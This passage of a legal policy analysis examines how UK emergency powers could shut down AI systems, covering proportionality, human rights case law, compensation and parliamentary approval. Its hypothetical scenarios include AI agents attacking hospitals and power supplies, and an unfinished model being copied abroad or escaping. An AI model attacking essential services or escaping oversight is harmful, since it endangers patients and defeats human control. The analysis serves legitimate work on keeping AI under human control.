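The amendment's supporters made a narrower claim. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on the amendment with Sobel. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported a post in which he said the power would help if attackers used British data centres, or if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. He argued that a country that could not "pull the plug" in those cases was not truly sovereign over AI. But Sobel's clause would rarely have covered the second case. Sobel does not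 think a national power is enough, and he also argued for an international ban in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

The supporters are right about the live attack. The machines are in Britain, so switching them off would help the hospitals whatever happened in American data centres. The government's argument about blocking access to models does not apply here, because officials would be stopping computers rather than blocking users. If some of the agents are running abroad, a British order would reduce the attack without ending it, but even that could save lives.

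Halting the training run would reduce the danger, because a model that never leaves the building where it is trained is much less likely to hurt anyone. But the company might move the run abroad. A saved copy of a large unfinished model might take up ten terabytes. At ten gigabits a second, it could leave the country in a little over two hours, and training could then resume in the United States. The ban on copying therefore matters as much as the order to stop. Ministers might also be able to use the Export Control Act 2002, which, according to Mondaq, could cover AI. Kokotajlo's objection still has force, since an order in Britain would not stop an equally dangerous run in Texas.

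The government is right about the foreign-hosted model. Britain can defend the systems under attack, but only someone in the United States can switch the model off. The Anthropic order suggests that the American government could cut off access within a day, so a call to Washington or to the developer would probably achieve more than emergency regulations. British officials might have little evidence of their own to offer, because Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute, according to a *Financial Times* report carried by LBC.

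Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that Britain's reliance on foreign technology gives other countries a kill switch over its infrastructure. In a white paper, researchers at the University of Surrey recommend running frontier models on computers in Britain to protect against a foreign shutdown. Doing so would also bring more models within reach of Part 2, though switching off a copy in Britain would not affect copies in America.

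## Proportionality, human rights and the courts

A court would probably uphold an order to stop the machines attacking hospitals, but would probably quash an order to close every data centre that runs AI. It might uphold or quash an order against a training run, depending on the evidence and how well ministers explained their choice of target. The company's main difficulty would be time, because emergency regulations last at most thirty days and few disputed cases reach a judgment that fast.

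### Two tests of proportionality

Emergency regulations must pass a proportionality test under the Civil Contingencies Act and, if they interfere with a Convention right, usually a second one under the Human Rights Act 1998. Section 23(1) of the Civil Contingencies Act, as enacted, allows a provision only if the person making the regulations is satisfied that its effect is "in due proportion" to the aspect or effect of the emergency it deals with.

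The section 23 test covers harm to anyone. Under the Human Rights Act, only a "victim" of a breach can complain, and an NHS trust cannot be a victim because public bodies have no Convention rights. If an order disconnected a hospital, the trust could rely on section 23 but not on the Human Rights Act, though its patients might be able to rely on both.

A company has a stronger challenge under the Human Rights Act than under section 23, because the court decides for itself whether the interference is proportionate. Section 23 depends on whether the minister was satisfied that the measure was in due proportion to the emergency. Under the Human Rights Act, the court also asks whether a milder measure would have worked. Suppose AI agents are using 40 machines in a building that holds 10,000, and patients are dying. Closing the whole building may well be in due proportion to the deaths. But if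 staff could switch off the 40 machines just as quickly, closing the building would probably breach the Human Rights Act. A court might read the same test into "due proportion", but section 23 does not expressly include it.

### What a court can do to the regulations

Courts can quash emergency regulations because section 30(2) treats them as subordinate legislation, even when they amend an Act. The Human Rights Act would otherwise treat them as primary legislation, which courts cannot quash, to the extent that they amend an Act. Without section 30(2), ministers could have protected a shutdown rule from being quashed by drafting it as an amendment to, say, the Computer Misuse Act.

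The House of Lords showed why this matters on 16 December 2004, four weeks after the Civil Contingencies Act became law. In *A v Home Secretary*, foreign terrorism suspects challenged their detention without trial. The judges quashed the ministerial order that had set aside the right to liberty, but they could only declare the Act that authorised the detentions incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Several of the men remained in detention until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the law.

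Section 23(5) forbids emergency regulations to amend the Human Rights Act. Without it, ministers could remove the court's power to quash the regulations in the same regulations that closed a data centre. Ministers almost certainly could not suspend the Act temporarily either, even though section 22 lets regulations "disapply or modify" an enactment and section 23(5) mentions only amending. Courts read powers to remove basic rights narrowly, and the minister must in any case be satisfied that the regulations respect Convention rights.

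Part 2 does not expressly prevent regulations from excluding judicial review, the procedure by which courts check that public bodies have acted lawfully. But the courts have resisted such exclusions since the *Anisminic* case in 1968, even when Parliament enacted them. They would be less likely to accept one made by a minister, particularly because section 22(5) requires ministers to have regard to the courts' ability to hear cases about the regulations.

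A court can strike out one unlawful regulation and keep the others if they still make sense without it, so a drafter should put the shutdown order and the inspectors' powers in separate regulations. Since 2022, courts in England and Wales have also been able to suspend a quashing order. A judge who found a shutdown too wide could therefore give ministers a few days to replace it, instead of letting the AI agents restart immediately.

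A data centre manager could also choose not to go to the High Court, and instead raise the same points as a defence if prosecuted. In *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), the court held that a man prosecuted for smoking on a train could argue in his defence that the ban was invalid, although he lost. This would be risky, because the manager could go to prison if the argument failed.

### Property and compensation

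Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention protects the possessions of companies as well as individuals. An AI company's possessions include its chips, its existing contracts and probably its models, but not profits it only hopes to make.

Courts distinguish depriving an owner of property from controlling its use. An order to leave chips switched off for thirty days controls their use, because the company still owns them and can use them afterwards. Deleting the only copy of a model is in substance a deprivation. Requisitioning a data centre for a month falls between the two, though a court would probably treat it as a control of use if the owner got the building back in working order.

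The distinction between taking property and controlling its use matters mostly for compensation. Since *James v United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights has held that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate. A control can be lawful without payment, but the lack of payment still counts against it. In *Mott v Environment Agency* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a salmon fisherman should have received compensation when new limits removed at least 95 per cent of the benefit of his fishery. A thirty-day halt is much less severe, but a series of such halts could come closer to the loss in *Mott*.

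Courts usually presume that a statute does not allow the government to take property without paying, but the words "with or without compensation" in section 22 displace that presumption. The Human Rights Act still applies, so ministers can leave compensation out of the regulations but may have to justify that choice in court.

The government has avoided paying compensation of this kind before. In 1964 the House of Lords held that it owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in Burma in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament cancelled the liability retrospectively with the War Damage Act 1965. Ministers could not use emergency regulations to cancel a liability that arose under the Human Rights Act.

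At £2 an hour for each chip, leaving 10,000 chips idle for thirty days costs £14.4 million. A large AI company could absorb that, but a small one might not survive. Ministers who stopped a training run on a disputed warning would be wise to offer compensation if the warning proved wrong. Compensation would cost little compared with the harm they feared and would make the order easier to defend. The case for paying a company is much weaker if its own carelessness let its agents attack hospitals.

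### Expression, privacy and a fair hearing

Article 10 protects the right to impart and receive information. British courts have not settled whether publishing an AI model, or running one that writes text, counts as expression. An Article 10 challenge to a halt on training would be weak, because an unfinished model on a private server conveys no information to anyone. A challenge to a ban on publishing a finished model would be stronger, and a challenge to a shutdown that also took newspapers offline would be stronger still.

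The European Court ruled on a similar problem in *Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012). A Turkish court had ordered a block on one website that allegedly insulted Atatürk's memory, and the authorities blocked all of Google Sites, which hosted it. A doctoral student lost access to his own unrelated academic site. The Court found a breach of Article 10, partly because nobody had checked whether a narrower block was possible. Before blocking a shared service, British officials should therefore record why they could not isolate the dangerous system.

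Article 8, which protects private life, matters more for the investigation than for the halt. Officers who trace agents through a cloud company's records may see other customers' medical files or private messages. The regulations should limit what officers can copy and how long they can keep it. Compelling an engineer to help is less of a problem, because Article 4, which prohibits forced labour, exempts service in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community.

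Article 6 entitles a company to a fair hearing before an independent court when an order determines its civil rights, such as the right to use its property. The hearing can usually come after an urgent halt, and judicial review will normally satisfy Article 6. But if there is time, English common law may require ministers to hear the company before acting, as it did in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2), a case about an Iranian bank.

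### The duty to protect life

The people whom a halt would protect also have rights. Article 2 requires the state to refrain from killing and to take reasonable steps to protect life. Under *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the authorities must act if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. This duty would probably cover patients in a hospital whose systems AI agents are disabling.

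The training run is closer to the facts of *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004). Methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned of the danger nearly two years earlier, but the authorities had done too little about it, and the European Court found that Turkey had breached Article 2. If ministers ignored a credible warning about an AI model and it later killed people, the victims' families could rely on this case. But the danger of an AI model escaping is not well understood, unlike that of methane on a rubbish tip.

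Article 2 gives ministers no extra power and rarely requires a particular measure. Ministers would mainly use it to show that the public's right to life was also at stake if a company presented the case as its own rights against mere government policy. But it can also count against a shutdown. If patients died because an order cut off a hospital's records, their families could argue that ministers should have found a safer way to stop the model.

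### Why derogation would help little

Article 15 allows a state to derogate from some Convention rights, temporarily suspending part of its obligations. The state can do this only during a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and the situation must strictly require the measures it takes. The Secretary of State can then designate the derogation under the Human Rights Act, and this designation narrows the Convention rights that British courts enforce.

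Ministers would gain little by derogating from the Convention to halt an AI system. The rights to property, expression and private life already allow restrictions for public safety, so a proportionate halt needs no derogation. A disproportionate halt is unlikely to qualify for one, because derogation allows only measures that are strictly required. The "due proportion" test in section 23 would still apply, because it does not depend on the Convention. Ministers also cannot derogate from the ban on retrospective criminal offences, or from Article 2 except for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war.

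The threat must also be actual or imminent, so derogation would be hardest to justify for the training run, when ministers might most want it. A derogation could itself be challenged in court, and the judges in *A v Home Secretary* quashed a derogation order. The United Kingdom did not derogate during the pandemic, when it kept most of its population at home.

### The Bank Mellat case

The most useful precedent is the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009, the Treasury ordered everyone in the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order resembled an emergency shutdown in that it named a particular company, took effect before Parliament had voted, and would have lapsed without Parliament's approval within 28 days.

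According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the bank estimated that it was losing about $25 million a year in revenue as a result, and it could not withdraw €183 million from its part-owned subsidiary in London. The bank had provided services to two organisations involved in Iran's weapons programmes, but the UK Human Rights Blog (2013) reported that the trial judge found it had done so unknowingly and despite conscientious checks.

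The Supreme Court used a test with four steps:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Given the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

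Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, required an "exacting analysis" of the evidence for the measure (quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013). He and Lord Reed agreed on the four steps but disagreed about the result. The law firm Dechert's note *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations* says the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in 2025 that these four steps are still the right test.

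The judges held by five to four that the order was disproportionate. The majority reasoned that any international bank, including other Iranian banks, ran the risk that a client was secretly buying for a weapons programme. In a passage reproduced in Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles*, Lord Sumption reasoned that excluding this bank was irrational if financial sanctions and risk warnings were enough for comparable banks. The majority also objected that the government had defended the order in court with reasons that ministers had not given Parliament, and that were partly inconsistent with what they had said there. The minority thought there were good reasons for leaving other banks out of the order, and would have given the Treasury more discretion.

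The judges also held, by six to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank comment before making the order. Fairness requires this when an order targets a particular person, unless consultation is impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. Only four of the nine judges, including Lord Sumption, found against the Treasury on both consultation and proportionality. Lords Neuberger and Dyson did so only on consultation, and Lord Carnwath only on proportionality. Lords Hope and Reed would have upheld the order on both points.

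Both Houses had approved the order in committee, and the court quashed it anyway. A vote in Parliament would not protect emergency regulations either.

### The three draft orders

The narrow order, which stops one model at one data centre, would pass the proportionality test if ministers used it against the live attack. Keeping hospitals running is important enough to justify limiting rights, and turning off the attacking machines directly serves that aim. The company's best argument would be that suspending one customer's account would have been enough. Officials could respond with a note showing that they had tried suspension, or that tracing the account would have taken too long. The exemption for machines that hospitals and banks need would also help the government's case.

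In that case, consulting the building's operator should not be difficult, and a ten-minute telephone call may be enough. Warning the attackers would defeat the order's purpose, but the operator is not one of them. The operator might also provide a better list of machines.

If ministers used an order like this to stop a named company's training run, *Bank Mellat* would be a bigger problem. The company would ask why they had chosen it when a rival was training a similar model. Ministers would have a good answer if testers had found that the company's model could disable hospital networks and nobody had found the same in the rival's, but a poor one if they had chosen the company because it was the largest. They should also listen to the company before they act, unless they fear that it will copy the model abroad in the meantime.

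The threshold order bans training above a set amount of computation throughout the United Kingdom. It avoids singling out any company, but it also stops training by companies whose models have raised no concern, and computation is only a rough guide to danger. If the warning concerns a single run, stopping that run is the obvious milder measure. To justify the wider ban, ministers would need evidence that other companies were using the same risky method or were about to reach the same capability. If only one company in Britain was over the threshold, a court would probably see the order as aimed at that company and expect ministers to have consulted it.

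A company might also argue that a British ban is pointless while similar training runs continue in Texas. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) weakens that argument. The case concerned sanctions on a British businessman and a Russian-owned yacht, imposed to put pressure on the Russian government. The court held that the government did not have to show that each sanction would achieve this alone, as long as each made some plausible contribution. But the judges were considering the combined effect of many sanctions, alongside measures by Britain's allies. If no other country restricted training, ministers would do better to argue that the order reduced the danger from models in Britain than the danger worldwide.

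In *Shvidler*, a licensing system that let sanctioned people apply for exceptions helped to make severe measures fair. The threshold order has a similar safeguard, because the AI Security Institute can permit a run to continue. That safeguard will count for little if the Institute has no staff to consider applications before the thirty days end.

The fair balance depends heavily on how likely the disaster is. Government economists value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. In the earlier example, testers saw a 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths, which is an expected loss of £400 million. Leaving the chips idle for thirty days would cost £14.4 million. On the company's figure of 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is only £2 million, less than the cost of the pause. A court would not do this calculation, and a month's pause may only postpone the harm, but the figures suggest that the hearing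 would mostly be about the testers' probability estimate.

The general shutdown would probably fail at the third step, because ministers could instead order operators to switch off only their AI chips. Even that narrower order would stop thousands of harmless systems. Ministers could perhaps defend it for a day or two if people were dying and investigators could not find the source, but they would struggle to defend it for thirty days.

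### How closely a court would look

Part 2 allows emergency regulations only if the person making them "is satisfied" that its conditions are met. Courts once read such words as leaving the decision almost entirely to the minister. In *Liversidge v Anderson*, decided during the Second World War, the majority of the House of Lords refused to examine whether the Home Secretary in fact had reasonable cause to detain a man. Lord Atkin dissented, and later judges preferred his view.

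Today a minister must have a reasonable basis for being satisfied. The House of Lords applied that approach against the Education Secretary in *Tameside* (1976), a dispute over grammar schools. It held that a court could check whether the necessary facts existed and whether the minister had asked the right question. The Privy Council went further in a St Kitts case reported in 1980. Emergency regulations let the governor detain people if he was "satisfied" that they were dangerous, and the Privy Council held that he needed reasonable grounds.

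A minister who relied on a careful report from the AI Security Institute would normally meet this standard, even if other experts disagreed. A court could rule against a minister who had misread the report, or had not asked whether an existing power would work, without having to decide which experts were right about the model.

Judges defer more to ministers on national security. In *A v Home Secretary*, all but Lord Hoffmann accepted the government's view that terrorism threatened the life of the nation, because this was largely a political judgment. But the House of Lords ruled against the government by eight to one, mainly because it was detaining foreign suspects while leaving equally dangerous British ones free. As in *Bank Mellat*, inconsistent treatment damaged the government's case more than any mistake about the danger. Ministers who stopped one AI model and left a similar one running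 would probably face the same argument.

The majority in *Shvidler* was more generous to ministers. It decided for itself whether the sanctions were proportionate, but gave ministers a wide margin because they had more expertise in security and foreign relations. Lord Leggatt thought judges would abdicate their responsibility by deferring to ministers on whether a restriction on someone's liberty was fair. He would have ruled for the businessman, though not for the yacht's owner. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025), an academic commentary, compared his dissent to Lord Atkin's.

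Ministers may not deserve such a wide margin on AI. They know more than judges about hostile states and the effects of losing the power grid, but they do not know more than a developer about how its own model behaves. The AI Security Institute might know more than the developer. A court would probably defer to ministers most on how much risk the public should bear and least on whether a narrower order was possible.

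Legal challenges to lockdowns had mixed results. The Court of Appeal's *Dolan v SSHSC judgment* (2020) rejected a challenge to England's first lockdown by the businessman Simon Dolan and others. The court held that the Health Secretary had the power to impose the lockdown under public health law, and refused to let the human rights arguments go to a full hearing. It also mentioned Part 2, but did not have to decide how its conditions worked. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Dolan’s latest lockdown defeat* (2020), the judges noted that emergency regulations depended on conditions about whether ministers could rely on existing legislation.

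Church leaders in Scotland succeeded a few months later in *Philip v Scottish Ministers* (2021), where Lord Braid held that closing churches for public worship was disproportionate. He accepted that ministers were entitled to a good deal of latitude in a pandemic, but found they had not shown why limits on numbers and other precautions they had previously allowed would no longer be enough. An AI company could use the same reasoning against a general shutdown, but it would be less persuasive because courts tend to protect religious worship more strongly than commercial activity.

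### Secret evidence

Some of the government's best evidence may be too dangerous to publish, such as a test report explaining how a model broke into a hospital network. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can consider sensitive national security material in a closed hearing. The company and its lawyers cannot attend, so a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues on the company's behalf. After seeing the material, the special advocate generally cannot discuss it with the company.

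Keeping evidence secret may be less unfair to an AI developer than to a terrorism suspect, since the developer can run its own tests on the model. Secrecy would be a greater handicap if the case depended on intelligence reports that a hostile state had stolen the model. In a 2009 case about terrorism suspects under curfew, the House of Lords held that the suspects had to be told enough of the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. Courts have not always required as much disclosure in cases with less serious effects on personal liberty.

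Judges do not always find secret evidence useful. The UK Supreme Court (2013) decided by six to three that it could hold a closed hearing in the *Bank Mellat* case, and by only five to four that it should. Afterwards, Lord Neuberger said that nothing in the secret judgment the court had examined could have affected the result. Ministers should publish a summary of the testers' findings if they can do so safely, because a closed hearing would also delay an urgent case.

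### Whether thirty days is long enough

A company could ask a judge for interim relief, meaning a temporary order pending the full case, within hours of receiving a shutdown order, but it would probably fail to get the shutdown suspended. Since the *Factortame* litigation of 1990, courts have been reluctant to suspend apparently valid law unless the challenge looks very strong. They also compare the harm that a wrong decision would cause either way. Wrongly keeping a training run paused costs the company money, whereas people may die if a judge wrongly lifts the order and an attack resumes.

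The company would have a much better chance of saving a model from deletion. A judge could order officials to keep a sealed copy until the case ended, which would preserve the company's property without letting anyone run the model.

A full hearing within thirty days is possible. On 28 August 2019, the government announced that it would prorogue Parliament, ending the session and suspending its work. The Supreme Court ruled the prorogation unlawful on 24 September, 27 days later, after lower courts in England and Scotland had heard the challenges. But the facts in that case were mostly undisputed. In a case about a training run, each side would have experts on what the model might do, and they would need time to examine the model.

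Most challenges take longer. The ruling on Scotland's churches came about eleven weeks after they closed. Ministers made the first English lockdown regulations on 26 March 2020, and Law & Religion UK's *COVID-19, Article 9 ECHR and judicial review* (2020) records that the High Court refused Dolan permission to proceed on 6 July, 102 days later. The Court of Appeal ruled in December. Bank Mellat waited more than three and a half years to win, and the order had long expired by then.

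If ministers replaced one set of regulations with another, the company might also have to start again. In Dolan's case, the Court of Appeal criticised "rolling" judicial review, in which claimants keep updating a case as events change. *Lockdown Measures not Ultra Vires the 1984 Act*, a digest of the case, says the court thought this particularly inappropriate when the regulations were changing quickly. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal urges consideration of rule changes to procedure*, the judges also complained that claims were becoming too long and complicated. A company should therefore challenge the first order quickly on its best two or three points, so that it has the evidence ready if it must challenge a second.

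A court can still rule after emergency regulations have lapsed if the question matters to the public, although there may be little left to quash. In *Article 39 v Secretary of State for Education*, the Court of Appeal held in November 2020 that the Education Secretary should have consulted more widely before relaxing children's social care rules in the pandemic. Because the regulations had expired, the court only declared that he had acted unlawfully.

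A late ruling could still help an AI company by clearing a manager accused of disobeying the order and making ministers more cautious about repeating it. English courts do not usually award damages just because a regulation was invalid, but the Human Rights Act allows them to do so for a breach of property rights. Bank Mellat sued the Treasury for damages after winning its challenge, and the government settled in 2019.

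## Making, approving and renewing the regulations

Ministers can bring emergency regulations into force within hours and without a vote, but both Houses of Parliament must usually approve them within about a week, and they lapse after thirty days at most. Thirty days should be enough to end the live attack. A thirty-day halt would only delay a training run, so how useful the power is against dangerous training depends largely on how often ministers can renew the regulations.

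### The King or a minister

Under section 20 as enacted, the King normally makes the regulations by Order in Council at a meeting of the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians and others. Mactaggart told MPs that the monarch and at least two Privy Counsellors must approve an order, usually orally, and that the monarch always acts on the government's advice (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 19*, 2004). The King is therefore very unlikely to refuse, and the practical question is how long the meeting would take to arrange.

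A senior minister can act alone only if satisfied that arranging an Order in Council would cause "serious delay". Under the Act, a delay is serious if it might cause serious damage, or might seriously obstruct efforts to prevent, control or mitigate such damage.

The Privy Council meets about once a month, usually with four ministers present, according to the background notes to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 26* (2004). But it can also meet between its routine dates. On 28 August 2019, it met with three ministers at Balmoral, the royal estate in Scotland, to prorogue Parliament, within about a day of the Prime Minister's formal advice to the Queen. Officials had been preparing since the middle of the month, so this does not show how quickly they could arrange a meeting without warning. The Council has also met by video link since the pandemic, which should cut the time needed to hours.

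Officials can arrange the Privy Council meeting while lawyers are drafting. If the lawyers need four hours to write the narrow order and the Palace can set up a video call in three, the Council adds almost no delay, and a minister would have trouble justifying signing alone. If the government already had a draft that it could finish in forty minutes, waiting for the Council would delay the order by more than two hours, and the minister could properly sign. Having a draft ready therefore makes it easier to justify acting without the King. An attack that brought down the telephone network would have the same effect, because nobody could set up the call.

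There would nearly always be time for an Order in Council to halt the training run. A minister could act alone only if the testers thought the model might escape that day.

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* expect the Home Secretary to take the lead, unless the emergency falls mainly within another minister's sector, in which case that minister may do so. The Technology Secretary might therefore sign an order against an AI company. Patrick Mercer wanted Parliament to give the power to a single minister for emergencies, but the Act's longer list of ministers is safer if an attack cuts some of them off from their officials. The list also includes the Commissioners of the Treasury, two of whom must sign together. MPs found this funny because several Commissioners are government whips, but Mactaggart said they were listed to include the Chancellor, who is not a Secretary of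 State.

### The opening declaration

Section 20(5) requires the regulations to begin with a statement that specifies the nature of the emergency and declares that the person making them is satisfied on four points, or five if a minister is acting alone. For the live attack, with the Home Secretary signing, it might read:

1. The Secretary of State makes these Regulations under section 20(2) of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.
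2. The emergency is that computer programs, believed to be AI agents, are operating from the data centre named in the Schedule and disrupting essential services in the South East and North West regions, including health services and the supply of electricity. This threatens serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life.
3. The Secretary of State declares that she is satisfied that the conditions in section 21 are met. The emergency is occurring, new provision is necessary to stop the programs, and the need for it is urgent.
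4. She is satisfied that these Regulations contain only provision which is appropriate for the purpose of preventing, controlling or mitigating the disruption described above.
5. She is satisfied that the effect of these Regulations is in due proportion to that disruption.
6. She is satisfied that these Regulations are compatible with the Convention rights.
7. She is satisfied that arranging an Order in Council would cause serious delay, because patients may die before the Privy Council can meet.

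In an Order in Council, the King would make the declaration and the last paragraph would go.

The second paragraph needs the most care, because every rule in the regulations must deal with an aspect or effect of the emergency that paragraph describes. The word "including" means that the regulations still cover the emergency if the agents later move on to the water supply. "Believed to be" protects the order if investigators later find that human hackers were responsible. For the training run, this paragraph would have to name the model, the harm it might cause and how. If the drafter cannot write that in two or three sentences, there is probably no emergency.

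The Act does not require reasons for the other points, but the draft gives a few. These reasons should be short and true, since the government may have to defend them in court months later.

A minister who cannot honestly make the declaration has no power to make the regulations, so the statement matters more than the Explanatory Notes suggest when they call it "symbolic" and compare it to the old proclamation of a state of emergency. The government at first resisted the human rights paragraph, telling the Joint Committee that an express reference in this Bill might cast doubt on how the Human Rights Act applied to other laws. Allan found this argument curious and proposed a similar safeguard anyway. UK Parliament's *emergency powers committee*, an extract from the Commons debates, shows that ministers later tabled their own amendment requiring the declaration. A minister must therefore think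 about Convention rights before signing, when it is still easy to narrow the order.

Officials should send the finished regulations straight to the people who have to obey them. Emergency regulations are a statutory instrument, the usual legal form for laws made by ministers. Under the Statutory Instruments Act 1946, someone accused of breaking an instrument has a defence if the government had not published it at the time, unless officials had taken reasonable steps to tell the public or those affected. An email and a telephone call to the data centre manager would probably be enough.

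### Consulting the devolved governments

If the regulations relate to Scotland, a senior minister must consult the Scottish Ministers before making them. For Northern Ireland, the minister must consult the First Minister and deputy First Minister, and for Wales, the National Assembly, now called the Senedd. None of them can veto the regulations.

The duty to consult the devolved administrations is weak. Under section 29, a minister can set it aside if he or she thinks urgency makes this necessary, and a failure to consult does not make the regulations invalid. A company therefore could not overturn a UK-wide shutdown by showing that ministers had not consulted the Scottish Government.

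The narrow order would need no consultation if it applied only to the South East. The threshold order and the general shutdown apply throughout the United Kingdom, so ministers would have to consult all three devolved governments or decide that there was no time. They would find it hard to claim there was no time in the case of the training run if the testers had given two weeks' warning. Consultation would also be useful in a general shutdown, because health is devolved and officials in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast know better than those in Whitehall which data centres their hospitals depend on.

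### A timetable for August 2027

Suppose ministers make the regulations on Tuesday 3 August 2027, during Parliament's summer recess, and lay them before Parliament the next day. Laying means formally delivering them to both Houses. The Commons accepts statutory instruments on days it is not sitting.

| Date | What happens | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 August | The King or a minister makes the regulations | 20 |
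| Wednesday 4 August | A minister lays them before Parliament | 27 |
| Saturday 7 August | Last day for both Houses to meet | 28 |
| Tuesday 10 August | Last day for both Houses to approve the regulations | 27 |
| Wednesday 1 September | The regulations lapse at the end of the day | 26 |

Each period includes its first day. The five days for recalling Parliament are therefore 3 to 7 August, and the thirty days end on 1 September. Regulations made at 11 pm on 3 August would have the same deadlines as regulations made that morning.

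The seven days for approval start when a minister lays the regulations, but the other two periods start when the King or a minister makes them. If ministers waited until 20 August to lay them, the deadline for approval would move to 26 August, and an unapproved shutdown could last more than three weeks. Ministers must lay the regulations "as soon as is reasonably practicable", so that delay would be unlawful unless they had an extraordinary excuse. But section 27 does not say that late laying makes the regulations void. Parliament would have a better remedy, because section 28 would have brought both Houses back by 7 August, and they could revoke the regulations before a minister laid them.

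In most recesses, the Commons returns early only if ministers ask the Speaker for a recall. Section 28 removes that choice by requiring the Speaker of each House to arrange a sitting within the five days if the House is not already due to meet by then. If Parliament is prorogued, the King must summon it by proclamation. Parliament can meet the deadline. It returned on 18 August 2021, three days after the Taliban took Kabul, and sat on a Saturday in April 2025 to debate steel.

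Section 28 does not cover dissolution, the period before a general election when there are no MPs. In 2024, forty days passed between the dissolution and the new Parliament's first meeting. Regulations made at the start of such a gap would lapse before Parliament could vote on them, and ministers could apparently then make new ones. A government in that position ought at least to have the opposition parties' agreement.

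### What Parliament can do

Each House must pass a resolution approving the regulations, so either can end them by refusing. The government normally has a majority in the Commons but not in the Lords. The Parliament Acts, which let the Commons override the Lords on most Bills, do not apply to regulations. The Lords very rarely reject regulations, and would be especially reluctant to do so while people were in danger.

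A defeat would not stop the regulations at once. If MPs voted against them on Saturday 7 August, the regulations would stay in force until the end of Tuesday 10 August, unless both Houses also voted to revoke them. An AI company might therefore have to keep its machines off until then. The Act does not forbid ministers from making the same regulations again on Wednesday. Doing so would be an obvious abuse unless the facts had changed, and a court would probably treat it as one.

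Both Houses can also amend the regulations, whereas Parliament must normally accept or reject ministers' regulations whole. If ministers had ordered every data centre that runs AI to close, MPs and peers could amend the regulations to require only that the AI chips be switched off. The change would take effect the next day unless they chose another time. Parliament could use this power to fix badly drafted regulations, but both Houses would have to agree on the same wording within a few days.

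MPs worried in 2004 that they would get too little time to debate approving the regulations, since the Commons usually allows only ninety minutes. Douglas Alexander accepted that this was unlikely to be enough and promised that ministers would provide more time, but he would not write the promise into the rules.

He also rejected Mercer's proposal that a committee of experienced MPs and peers should check emergency regulations before they took effect, unless there was no time. Alexander pointed out that a government with bad intentions could claim there was no time. He preferred the existing practice of briefing opposition leaders in confidence. For AI, such briefings might be among the more useful steps ministers could take. They could show the Leader of the Opposition a test report too dangerous to read out in the Commons before asking her party to vote for the order.

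### What survives when the regulations end

Regulations may specify an earlier end date. Alexander said that ministers could also revoke them at any time under the Interpretation Act 1978, and that the government would keep them under review (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 25*, 2004). For the narrow order, ministers might begin with three days and extend it only if the agents came back.

When the regulations lapse, the prohibitions end but their past effects remain. Sections 26 and 27 preserve "anything done by virtue of the regulations". Alexander's examples were a conviction, a payment of compensation and an appeal already under way. Parliament's refusal to approve the regulations a few days later would not bring back destroyed equipment or a deleted model. Prosecutors could probably charge someone afterwards for disobeying the order while it was in force.

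The proposal in TheyWorkForYou's *New clause 3* (2004) would have helped owners in that position by giving people a right to compensation for losses they would have avoided if Parliament had rejected or amended the regulations from the start. Part 2 contains no such right. If officials destroyed £20 million of chips on 4 August and MPs rejected the regulations on 7 August, the company would have to rely on any compensation scheme in the regulations, or sue. This is a strong reason to avoid irreversible action before the vote.

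An official might try to use the same wording to extend a halt, for example by directing a company on 31 August to keep its chips off until Christmas. The direction would come before the regulations lapsed, so it would arguably be something "done" under them. A court should reject this argument, because otherwise one direction could defeat the thirty-day limit. The company would then be free to restart at midnight on 1 September.

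### What thirty days can achieve

In the live attack, thirty days is probably more than ministers need. Staff could switch off the machines on the first day, and investigators could spend the rest of the month copying evidence and looking for other copies of the agents. Hospitals may take longer to recover, but repairing computers does not require emergency law. Disruption lasted for months after criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, in June 2024.

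A training run that would have finished in November would finish in December. The company could restart it from a saved copy on 2 September, with the same method and the same risk, so the month's delay is valuable only if people use it. The AI Security Institute could test the unfinished model, the developer could try to fix any problems the testers found, and Parliament could pass a Bill. Passing a Bill in about that time is realistic, since the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a long and controversial law, took 32 days from introduction to royal assent.

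With the foreign-hosted model, thirty days gives British hospitals and power companies time to disconnect or repair the systems under attack. The regulations would not affect the model itself, but ministers could use the time to persuade Washington or the developer to act.

### Renewing the regulations

Section 26 lets ministers make new regulations as often as the old ones lapse. Each time, the King or a minister must be satisfied that there is an emergency and an urgent need for new law, make the declaration, consult if there is time, and win two more votes in Parliament. Alexander contrasted this with the 1920 Act, under which he said a monthly royal proclamation could keep regulations going without further approval by Parliament.

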